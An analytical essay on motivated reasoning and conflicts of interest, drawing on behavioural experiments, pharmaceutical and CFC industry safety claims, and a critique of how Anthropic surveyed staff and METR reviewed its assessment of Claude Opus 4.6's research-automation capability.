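When the choice was free, 45% of a general sample and 55% of people who said they worked in finance or law asked to see the draw first. When the choice cost money, to test whether people cared about the order, 30% paid to see the draw first and 41% paid to see their commission first. Those who preferred to see the draw first had also behaved more honestly in a separate task, and were more willing not to learn their commission at all. Some people apparently foresee that knowing the commission will affect their judgment and try to prevent it, while others seem to want their judgment to be affected.

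Advisers got the order they had chosen only 75% of the time, so the researchers could separate the effect of the order from the effect of character. When the draw and the commission pointed to different products and advisers got their chosen order, those who had asked to see the commission first recommended the product that paid the commission 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked to see the draw first. When advisers got the opposite of what they wanted, the two groups did not differ. Advisers who wanted to see the commission first but had to see the draw first gave significantly less self-serving advice than those who got their wish. A rule that hides the incentive until after the first judgment can therefore help even with people who would not have chosen it. *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that financial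 advisers might learn their commission on a new product only after studying it.

In their experiment, the order made no difference when the draw and the commission favoured the same product. An order test at a lab would likewise find nothing, however biased the staff were, if it used only models that had passed their tests, because the evidence and the commercial interest would both favour a launch. The test would need cases in which the evidence is bad but a launch would still be profitable. If such cases are rare, the lab or an outsider would have to invent some and mix them in with the real ones.

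### Judging a policy and arguing for it

Party loyalty doesn't always produce an order effect. Little and Nunnari showed six real ballot propositions to 1,500 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each proposition had supporters and opponents among politicians of both parties, so the researchers could truthfully list Democratic supporters for some participants and Republican supporters for others. Each participant also read a reason for or against the proposition, either before or after seeing the endorsements. If party loyalty distorts how people read a reason, an endorsement from their own party should sway them more when they see it before the reason.

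An endorsement from a participant's own party instead of the other one raised support by about 12 percentage points. Showing the endorsement first did not increase its effect. The effect was slightly smaller in that case, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and the data were precise enough to make an increase of even one point unlikely. Participants rated reasons as more persuasive when they agreed with them. Many earlier researchers took this pattern for motivated reasoning, but people who sincerely think that their own views and their party's are usually sound would do the same.

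In a second experiment, another 1,500 people each wrote arguments about three of these propositions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against, and offered a bonus for being more persuasive than a rival. Everyone read four pieces of information before writing. When participants learned their side only after reading, those who had to argue for a proposition ended up about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. The gap was nearly 12 points when they knew their side from the start. The researchers also asked for opinions after each piece of information, and about half of the extra gap had already appeared by the end of the reading. They found little evidence that people remembered convenient facts better. It seems more likely that people gave those facts more weight as they read.

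The null result on party loyalty does not rule out motivated reasoning, because an order test would not detect a motive that had already shaped people's starting beliefs. Order effects can also arise without a motive, because people tend to remember the first and last items in any series. For this reason, Little and Nunnari always put the endorsement or the assigned side either first or last. Still, the contrast between two such similar experiments is good evidence that having to argue for a conclusion distorts people's judgment more than merely favouring it does.

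A lab employee might be in either position. An engineer who runs a test and records how often a classifier failed is like the voters in the first experiment, who had loyalties but only had to judge. Someone drafting a risk report is more like the arguers in the second. The writer of a claim in Anthropic's risk report, for example, probably knows which conclusion it supports before collecting the evidence for it, and has to convince colleagues, executives and outside readers.

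The resemblance is imperfect. A risk report's conclusion isn't assigned at random, a drafter who finds alarming evidence can presumably ask to change the claim, and colleagues will object to weak arguments. But a drafter also spends weeks on the case, while the participants wrote for a few minutes. On balance, the drafter seems closest to the participants who knew their side from the start, the group whose judgments shifted most. If that is right, a lab would get better estimates of risk by collecting them before anyone starts drafting, from people who will not have to defend the result.

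### Private opinions after a public role

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people who argue a side for a living privately hold a more accurate opinion that a confidential interview could bring out.

In one experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half of the auditors imagined that the company itself had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. Imagining a different client had some effect even though nobody's fee or career depended on the answer. Many of the auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing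 justice. The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures also leaned towards the client, but by too little to rule out chance. A later trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how dependence on the client affects real environmental audits by changing who chose and paid the auditors.

The evidence on private opinions comes from an experiment with members of the public. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each advised by an agent. All four read the same material. Afterwards, the agents gave the experimenter a confidential valuation. They were told to be as impartial as possible and offered a bonus for coming close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Because the agents were randomly assigned to sides, neither different information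 nor different prior beliefs can explain a gap of that size. The agents apparently could not set aside their side's view even when they had a financial incentive to do so.

The agents knew they were biased but underestimated by how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their valuation was $4.2 million below the experts'. In a second round of the experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were. A lab employee who admits to some bias and claims to have corrected for it may be sincere and still have corrected far too little.

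The agents' private valuations were biased to a similar degree whether they received a flat fee, received a share of their side's gains, or depended on their client for future work. Moore and colleagues concluded that being answerable to one side mattered more than pay. But the experiment had only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. It does show that bias can arise without a financial stake. Taking away safety staff's shares in the company might therefore help less than expected if they still reported to the people who wanted to launch.

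### From volunteers to labs

The stakes in these experiments ranged from 15 cents to a few dollars, while a launch can be worth a great deal to a lab and its employees. Larger stakes might strengthen the wish for a particular answer, but they might also make people more careful. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia reduced what advisers could gain by distorting their beliefs, only 13% asked to see the commission first, but raising the gain above its original level did not produce a matching increase in requests. They suggest that a large enough payment leaves people less torn about taking it, so they have less need to deceive themselves. These results can't be extrapolated to an employee whose savings are in the company's shares.

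The participants also judged alone, without reviewers, whereas many people work on a risk report. Whether that reduces the bias depends on whether they lean the same way. If ten assessors each understate a danger by a similar amount, their average will understate it too. A reviewer who leans the other way could catch the error.

Random assignment is even harder to copy. Spamann (2024) describes a study in which practising lawyers' forecasts of their own cases favoured their own side. It also describes the objection that lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Any comparison between a lab's staff and outsiders has the same problem, because the staff chose to work there. An experimenter can rule out this selection effect by assigning people to sides at random, but no lab hires at random.

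The most serious obstacle is that lab staff always know that a launch will bring in money, whereas an experimenter can keep quiet about a commission for ten minutes. But staff may not know how a test will come out. People who must say in advance what a result would mean cannot change their interpretation to suit it, so a risk threshold fixed before testing works as a rough order test. Little and Nunnari describe related work by Lilley and Wheaton, who found that people changed their beliefs less in response to a real finding than to the same finding presented as hypothetical, especially when it was unfavourable. Fixing the threshold early gives only partial protection, because whoever sets it still knows that a lenient one will make a launch more likely.

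## Companies whose safety arguments also made them money

Outsiders cannot run an order test on a company. They usually have to wait, sometimes for years, until a regulator, a court or better science shows whether a company's safety claim was sound. They can then look back at how the company behaved before the claim began to make it money. Three older cases have reached that stage. In each, a company said one of its own products was too dangerous to keep selling. Each company had a replacement with better commercial prospects, so the statement was less against its interest than it sounded.

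### Suboxone and the risk to children

Suboxone treats opioid addiction. Its maker, Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals (later Indivior), first sold it as a tablet that dissolves under the tongue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the tablets in October 2002. The FDA protected them from generic copies for seven years because it did not expect the company to recover its costs. Sales instead passed $700 million a year by 2009, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2019) from the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against the parent company.

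Generic drugs typically take more than 80% of a brand's sales within six months, because pharmacists may, and often must, hand out the cheaper copy if it comes in the same form. In September 2010 the company launched Suboxone as a dissolving film, with patents running to at least 2023. Pharmacists could not substitute a generic tablet for the film.

On September 18, 2012, the company told the FDA that it was discontinuing the tablets, and a week later it publicly gave safety as the reason. The film came in single sealed pouches, but the tablets came in child-resistant bottles, so a child who got into a bottle could swallow several doses. The company also filed a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone may make to the FDA, asking the agency to hold back generic tablets unless they came in child-resistant single-dose packs and were accompanied by a programme to educate people about the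 risk to children.

There was an innocent explanation for the timing. In its announcement, which appears in BioSpace's *Reckitt Benckiser Plc Attacked Over Plan to Stop Making Suboxone Heroin* (2012), the company cited a new analysis it had received that month. Tim Baxter, a doctor at the company, also said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Reckitt Benckiser official* that the petition had coincided with new data on accidental exposure. A careful company with alarming new data would act at once, even if competitors were about to enter the market.

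On February 22, 2013, the FDA denied the petition and approved two generic tablets. That June, the agency reported in *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) that it had updated its review and still found no sign that the tablets "were, or should have been, withdrawn from sale for reasons of safety".

The agency's answer concerned the danger, but the company's earlier conduct says more about its motive. Much of what we know about that conduct comes from a lawsuit by a group of US states. Goldberg (2017), in *In re Suboxone (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone) Antitrust Litigation*, set out the states' allegations, which a judge has to treat as true at that stage of a case:

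- From 2005 the company sold the tablets in single-dose packs outside the United States, but it never switched its American tablets to them.
- In March 2007 an internal email described a plan to launch the film in June 2009, move patients to it, and withdraw the tablets before October 2009.
- In August 2009 the FDA turned down the film at first, partly because it feared that children might take it by accident.
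- On August 30, 2012, the company told the FDA that the tablets needed no further changes, and that it had considered and rejected single-dose packs for them.
- During months of talks with generic manufacturers about a shared safety programme, the company never mentioned the concerns that it announced that September.

The 2007 email is the strongest evidence about motive. It was written more than five years before the analysis that the company later gave as its reason for withdrawing the tablets, and it scheduled the withdrawal for when their protection from generics ended. The email does not prove that anyone invented the danger, since a company can plan a withdrawal for commercial reasons and later find a good safety reason. But such an email is much more likely if the commercial incentive came before the safety concern.

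Outsiders could not read that email in 2012, but they could see the packaging in shops. The company petitioned the FDA to require single-dose packs from its competitors, yet it sold its own American tablets in bottles until March 2013, six months after calling them a risk to children. That delay is weak evidence by itself, because an abrupt withdrawal could have disrupted patients' treatment. According to the states, the FDA also noticed that the petition was inconsistent with the company's own behaviour, and referred the matter to the FTC.

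The parent company, Reckitt Benckiser Group, agreed in 2019 to pay $1.4 billion to resolve federal investigations but denied any wrongdoing, according to iNFOnews' *Reckitt Benckiser pays $1.4 billion in opioid settlement*. A year later, an Indivior subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony. According to the Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge*, it admitted that in October 2012, weeks after the petition, it sent Massachusetts' public health insurance programme data falsely indicating that the film had the lowest rate of accidental child exposure in the state of any drug containing buprenorphine, Suboxone's main ingredient. Indivior's former chief executive went to prison for six months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Medical Director of Suboxone Manufacturer Indivior Sentenced*. The companies settled the government's claims about the petition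 itself, and those claims remain allegations.

Part of this story is therefore about false statements to officials, which need not involve motivated reasoning. Some employees may still have sincerely believed that pouches protected children. Unlike an order test, comparing a company's claim with its earlier conduct can expose both liars and people who are sincere but biased.

### OxyContin, where the FDA agreed

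Two months after it denied the Suboxone petition, the FDA accepted a similar argument about OxyContin, a Purdue Pharma painkiller that the agency had approved in December 1995. The pill released its opioid slowly, but people who abused it crushed it to get the drug all at once. In April 2010 the FDA approved a version that was harder to crush, and that August Purdue told the agency that it had stopped shipping the original. Three petitions then asked the FDA to rule that Purdue had withdrawn the original for reasons other than safety or effectiveness, a ruling that would have let other companies copy it.

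The timing looked as bad as Suboxone's. The FDA ruled on April 16, 2013, the day a patent on OxyContin was due to expire (Karst, 2013, *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*). It found that Purdue had withdrawn the original OxyContin for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and refused to accept generic versions of it. Purdue therefore escaped the usual kind of generic competition, although a more expensive route to approval remained open in some cases, according to *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

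This time, physical and clinical evidence supported the claim. The FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) describes tests in which the new pill better resisted crushing, breaking and dissolving, and turned into a thick gel in water. Recreational users with a history of snorting drugs liked the finely crushed new pill less than the crushed original. The agency expected the new version to make injection difficult and to reduce snorting. It found that studies outside the laboratory suggested, but did not confirm, a fall in abuse by those routes. It also left open whether people who could no longer crush the pill would swallow more of it or turn to another drug.

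The FDA compared the original with the new pill. Both gave patients the same benefit, but the original carried a greater risk of some kinds of abuse, so the FDA concluded that its benefits no longer outweighed its risks once the new pill existed. The original had not become any more dangerous in 2010. This reasoning gives a company an honest reason to condemn a product just when it has a better one to sell, and the replacement may well have a fresh patent.

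None of this shows that Purdue acted out of concern for safety. It had sold the original OxyContin for more than fourteen years, and the FDA called the drug's history of abuse extensive and well documented. The FTC accused Indivior of moving patients to a new version of its drug before generics arrived in order to profit, so Purdue's decision to stop shipping the original 32 months before its patent was due to expire may not have been a sacrifice. Still, an observer who judged by timing alone would have rejected both companies' safety claims and, by the FDA's assessment, been wrong about Purdue's.

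A third decision came that June, after Endo, the maker of the opioid painkiller Opana ER, had also asked the FDA to treat an original formulation as unsafe. The FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) found that the formulation had not been withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Generic copies of Opana ER were already on sale. RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Decision Permitting Sale* suggests that this might have led the FDA to require stronger evidence, because agreeing with Endo would have meant removing several products from the market. The FDA did not cite that difference. If it played a part, even a regulator with nothing to gain from either company's sales may find some conclusions easier to reach than others.

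The remedy in the Suboxone case shows how hard it is to write a rule against such tactics. Indivior promised the FTC that it would not withdraw a drug, or otherwise disadvantage it, after getting approval for another with the same active ingredient. It also agreed to tell the FTC about any future petition to the FDA and to give both agencies all the relevant data. A general ban on such withdrawals would have prevented the Suboxone switch, but it would also have kept the original OxyContin on sale. The duty to share data is easier to defend, since a company with a sound claim loses little by sharing it.

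### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the world's largest producer, with more than half of American capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont went from fighting regulation to asking for it.

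DuPont at first told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for more research. A spokesman said related industries contributed over $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people. The company also pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". This was an early promise to act once a threshold was reached, but it gave no figure for ozone loss and did not say who would decide which research was credible.

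DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported limits on worldwide CFC production. It backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required a 50% cut by 2000, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. In an account on a congressional committee's website, DuPont says it was "responding to the rapid advances in the science". Its chairman, Richard Heckert, recalled that the company acted without hesitation once hard evidence appeared.

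Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money and politics. Consumer pressure and a US ban on CFCs in most spray cans had left American producers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices did not rise for more than a decade. Substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and producers expected to sell them for five to ten times as much. But customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying that companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

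DuPont's long resistance to CFC regulation is consistent with both scientific and commercial motives. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimates of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, well below earlier figures, and DuPont withdrew funding from its research on substitutes. The lower estimates gave the company less scientific reason to look for alternatives, and it also had less commercial reason because the threat of regulation had faded and substitutes had no market.

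The change in 1986 is harder to explain by money alone. CFCs had been only modestly profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont's scientists had already identified possible substitutes, yet for years the company opposed the regulation that would have created a market for them. After the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in 1985, DuPont's own scientists found that rising CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. But the hole also alarmed the public and made strict US regulation look likely, and DuPont preferred an international treaty that would bind its foreign competitors too. So the science probably did influence DuPont, partly by changing how much the company could expect to earn.

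Comparing American and European producers adds to the case that money influenced their positions. European companies had access to the same published science, but they still sold CFCs for spray cans, a market that American producers had largely lost. They accepted limits reluctantly, and only at levels that allowed output to keep growing. If the evidence alone had decided each company's position, American and European producers should have changed their positions at roughly the same time. The comparison is far from controlled, since the Europeans also suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes.

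The best test of DuPont's own explanation is what happened in March 1988. On March 4, Heckert wrote to US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in emissions, in a letter quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace. Later that month, an international scientific panel reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. DuPont's policy statement on ending production is dated March 24. The evidence had changed a great deal in those twenty days, but the costs of making CFCs and their substitutes can hardly have moved. A DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision.

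That sequence is evidence that the science mattered, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect chosen its course in 1986, so by 1988 it was mainly deciding how fast to go. Its officials also understood that the panel's findings would speed up regulation, and one vice-president wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the credit. If everyone in the room already knew the commercial case, they had no need to discuss money that week.

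DuPont's treatment of its own substitutes also helps to compare the explanations. Some of these substitutes, called HCFCs, destroy ozone too, though much less than CFCs do. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs as well, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them soon. It hoped that HCFCs would meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. The company had started to stress the risks of delay with CFCs, but it was again arguing against rapid restrictions on something it planned to sell.

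DuPont had a respectable argument for treating HCFCs differently from CFCs. It said that without HCFCs, many customers would keep using CFCs for longer and more chlorine would reach the atmosphere. Some of the substitutes had less than 2% of the ozone-destroying potential of a common CFC. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and by 1991 DuPont accepted regulation of the most harmful ones. So the inconsistency counts against DuPont, but less than if the two kinds of chemical had been equally harmful.

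DuPont's warning about CFCs was correct. In 1987, research aircraft over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine compounds were destroying ozone. Even if DuPont supported limits largely to sell substitutes, anyone who dismissed its warning for that reason would have been wrong about the ozone layer.

### What a denial rate can show

If the FDA denies most petitions that could delay a generic, companies may be filing them mainly to gain time, though the denial rate alone may not settle the question. The agency has long worried about this use of petitions, according to RAPS's *NEJM Perspective*. Once generics have taken 80% of the sales of a drug that earned $700 million a year, its maker is losing about $47 million in sales every month. Even a petition that is certain to fail can therefore pay for itself if it delays approval by a few weeks.

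But a high denial rate could occur whether most petitioners are sincere or most are stalling. Suppose the FDA denied 90% of such petitions. Every petitioner might be sincere, and the agency might demand strong proof before it keeps a cheaper medicine off the market. Or 80% of petitioners might be stalling and lose 95% of their cases, while the sincere 20% lose 70% of theirs. In the second case, a denial would raise the chance that a particular petitioner was stalling only from 80% to 84%. An approval would be stronger evidence, lowering the chance to 40%.

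A count of denied petitions also combines different reasons for denial. The Suboxone petition made several requests, and the FDA turned them down on different grounds. It found that the evidence did not support the safety claim. It said it had no legal authority to require generic labels to carry warnings about children that the original label lacked. And it called the request for a ruling on the tablets' withdrawal premature, because the company was still selling them. Only the first ground concerns the danger to children, but the petition would be counted as a single denial.

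It also matters whether a petition would help or delay generics. The three OxyContin petitions sought to clear the way for generics, and the FDA decided against them. If researchers counted them with petitions that could delay generics, they would be treating petitions from the brand's opponents as the brand's own.

Readers can use the denial rate to judge how much to rely on a petition's safety claim before anyone has reviewed it. If nine in ten such petitions fail, the claim in a new one deserves little weight without further evidence, whether they usually fail because of bad faith, wishful thinking or poor data.

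### Which observations helped

In all three cases, timing alone was weak evidence. Other observations were more useful for judging whether a claim was sound, or whether a company was sincere or opportunistic.

| Question | Suboxone tablets | Original OxyContin | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company act on the danger before it paid to? | No, according to the states' allegations | It acted only once it had a replacement | No, it resisted for over a decade |
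| Did it apply the same standard to its other products? | No, it did not adopt for its US tablets the packs it wanted required of competitors | Unclear | Only partly, since it defended its HCFCs |
| Did a body with no commercial stake agree? | No | Yes | Yes |

If a company acts on a safety concern before doing so is profitable, that is strong evidence that the concern is sincere. Failing to act early is much weaker evidence of insincerity, because the company may not have known about the danger or may have had nothing safer to offer. Purdue, for example, could not have moved patients to a crush-resistant pill before it had one, although it could have warned about the original pill or sold less of it.

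Consistency is easier for outsiders to check, because a company's other products are usually public. The comparison works best when the products differ in what they earn but not in how dangerous they are. A Suboxone tablet is about as dangerous to a child whichever company makes it, so little except commercial interest could explain why only competitors' tablets should need single-dose packs. HCFCs and CFCs differ much more in the harm they do, so a company could have an honest reason to treat them differently. Outsiders could make the same comparison for an AI lab that warns about a competitor's model while selling a similar one.

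When a body with no stake agrees with a company's safety argument, its agreement is evidence about the danger but almost none about the company's motive. DuPont and Purdue both got that agreement after years of selling the product in question. The verdict is informative only if the body could have decided either way. In the first half of 2013 the FDA rejected the safety claims about Suboxone and Opana ER and accepted the one about OxyContin, so it was at least not giving every company the same answer. Such a body can still include people from the industry. The ozone panel of 1988 had one industry member, an atmospheric scientist from DuPont, who then urged the company to curtail production.

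An independent verdict can still come too late to change who profits. The FDA took five months to answer the Suboxone petition, and the court cases lasted years longer. By the time generic tablets went on sale in March 2013, 85% of Suboxone prescriptions were for the film.

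## Unequal scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome results

How a lab handles its own test results can give evidence of motivated reasoning while the lab is still deciding what to do, sooner than a regulator or a court does. Unequal scrutiny means examining unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" when they like a conclusion and "Must I believe this?" when they dislike it. Nearly every claim has something for it and something against it, so they can usually accept the conclusions they like and reject the ones they don't.

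Unequal scrutiny is hard to catch because each step looks like good practice. A team that gets an alarming result is right to look for a bug, but it will miss bugs in reassuring results if it doesn't check those too.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated the effect with strips of paper. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the experiment. The psychologists told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and watched for it to turn green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone got the same result. People waited longer before accepting that result when it meant they had the deficiency.

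### Surprise without a wish

Different starting beliefs could explain this result just as well as a wish could, as in Little's equivalence. Most people assume they are healthy, so those who expect the strip to turn green can sensibly suspect it is just slow when it stays blank, while those who expect it to stay blank have nothing to explain. Edwards and Smith (1996) described it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine new information.

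A lab can also have good reason to check alarms harder than passes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Testing 1,000 models would produce 68 alarms, 49 of them false, and 932 passes, one of them wrong. An alarm is therefore about 670 times as likely to be wrong as a pass, so a team with time for only one recheck should usually choose an alarm. But rechecking a pass is more useful if missing a dangerous model is more than 670 times as bad as holding back a safe one, which is plausible for the catastrophes that risk reports discuss.

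Results that are both surprising and welcome help to show whether a team rechecks results because they are surprising or because they are bad news, since only a team that reacts to surprise will recheck them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, includes such a result. The model did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on a set of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful, and the participants made slightly more critical errors. It is surprising for a stronger model to help less with dangerous biology, and it is also convenient for the lab. If a lab investigates results like this as readily as it investigates alarming ones, surprise probably explains its extra checks.

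To make the comparison fair, staff would have to write down, before seeing the results, how likely they think each one is. Otherwise, anyone can say afterwards that the unwelcome result was the surprising one.

### The survey of sixteen employees

The best-documented example from a lab concerns whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI progress dangerously. At the time, a model met Anthropic's threshold for this ability if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

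Anthropic had tests meant to rule this out, but most of them could no longer do so for Opus 4.6. The model scored 0.612 on one set of research tasks, just above 0.6, the threshold below which Anthropic would have been confident that it fell short. On another task, it sped up code 427-fold using an experimental scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours.

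A low score on these tests would have shown that the model could not do the job, but a high score did not show that it could. That reasoning is sound, and Anthropic did not otherwise favour low scores, since it counted the highest score that any version of the model had achieved. Still, a low score would have settled the question in the lab's favour, and when the score was high, the lab looked for other evidence.

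The other evidence was mainly a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". It explained that several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported no similar conversations with the other eleven.

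In the system card, Anthropic published both the original answers and the follow-ups, and it called the case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model". But in a table in the February risk report, it wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and did not mention that five of them, nearly a third, had first answered differently.

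The choice of participants may also have affected the answers. Earlier surveys concentrated on heavy users of Claude, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. It reasoned that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, though it conceded that people with little experience of a model may not know what it can do. Either sample is defensible, but the change of sample could by itself explain why staff's estimates of their productivity gains were, according to the risk report, more modest than in the earlier surveys.

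Anthropic had fairly little to gain from the answer. Under its policy at the time, a model that crossed the threshold needed a written argument about the dangers of misaligned goals and a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic prepared the written argument anyway, because it was unsure whether the model had crossed. That makes a strong directional motive less likely. But the finding was still convenient, because Anthropic's case in the risk report for continuing to develop and release models rested partly on the risks being low.

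In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written when the model came out, Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey in deciding to release the model. He still accepted the release and thought other labs' systems were worse.

### METR's review

On May 8, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR had seen the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups, which outsiders had not. It grades an issue as "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it would lead METR to disagree with that conclusion. METR called none of the issues critical.

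| Problem | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| The lowest answer available was "<50% chance" | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people who gave alarming answers | Minor |
| The title and wording leaned towards ruling the capability out | Minor |
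| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, but "was clearly answering something different" in the survey. That may be right, but someone who misunderstood the question the first time and didn't answer it the second has said neither yes nor no. METR more accurately reported that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other fifteen, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%.

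The range of possible answers matters more for the conclusion. If all sixteen employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have had to choose the most reassuring option, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A rating of "very low" risk needs much stronger evidence than that. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

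The survey's title named a safety level, and its opening line told staff that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the framing might have encouraged lower answers, though it did not object to telling people the purpose.

METR also worried that the follow-ups might have done so, since people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone in this case, though it had seen only summaries.

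METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the risk report inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It based its agreement largely on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any of the relevant sciences. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

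The review therefore shows that the argument's flaws favored the convenient conclusion, although that conclusion was probably right. It does not establish that anyone's reasoning was motivated, since a small team working to a release date could write a poor question without wanting a particular answer. But the limited range of answers, the wording and the choice of whom to re-ask would all tend to make the model look less capable, and honest mistakes should sometimes have the opposite effect.

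### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the public report. One would say that a participant had never directly answered. The other would describe the three months of scaffolding improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey, because leaving it out made the staff's answers sound slightly more reassuring than they were. METR prepared a second version of its review assuming Anthropic would make both changes, and its verdict on the evidence stayed the same.

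For its next survey, in April, Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic published those figures without asking anyone to reconsider. A draft list of objections that METR sent Anthropic on March 25 may have prompted this change.

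Anthropic added that it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had in February. If it meant a dialogue with only the people who had given alarming answers, the numbers could hardly have risen. Talking to the other 13 as well might have raised them.

In April, 5 of 18 staff gave alarming answers, about the same share as in February before the follow-ups (5 of 16). Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, relying mainly on its experience using the model for everyday work. By then it had a more demanding threshold, so the two decisions are not strictly comparable. Even so, Anthropic could probably have published the original February answers in the risk report and defended the same conclusion.

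The objection about faster research has become more important since then. METR pointed out that AI could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction, and that this might be enough to speed up progress enormously. By August, according to Webull, Anthropic believed AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk as low but was less confident in its assessment, because its tests no longer captured improvements in the models. According to its *Updates* page, METR reviewed that assessment too, in November.

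### Why re-asking only one side matters

Following up on only one kind of answer can change a survey's result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose five of sixteen people first give an alarming answer. Suppose also that some people misread the question, so that 30% of alarming and reassuring answers alike change when someone explains it.

- If the lab re-asks only those five, 30% of them change their minds and the expected number of alarms falls to 5 × 0.7 = 3.5.
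- If it re-asks all sixteen, 30% of the other eleven also change, which adds 3.3 alarms and brings the expected total to 6.8.

On these assumptions, 6.8 is the better estimate of what the staff believe. The one-sided follow-up would produce a figure about half as large, even if every conversation were friendly and every changed answer sincere. A second round with only the remaining alarms would reduce that figure again, to about 2.5.

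In the real follow-ups, four of the five people who had given alarming answers moved to the lowest option, and the fifth gave no direct answer. If each answer had only a 30% chance of changing, four or more would change about 3% of the time. So either the alarming answers were much more likely to be mistaken, as Anthropic's explanation implies, or something about the conversations encouraged people to change them.

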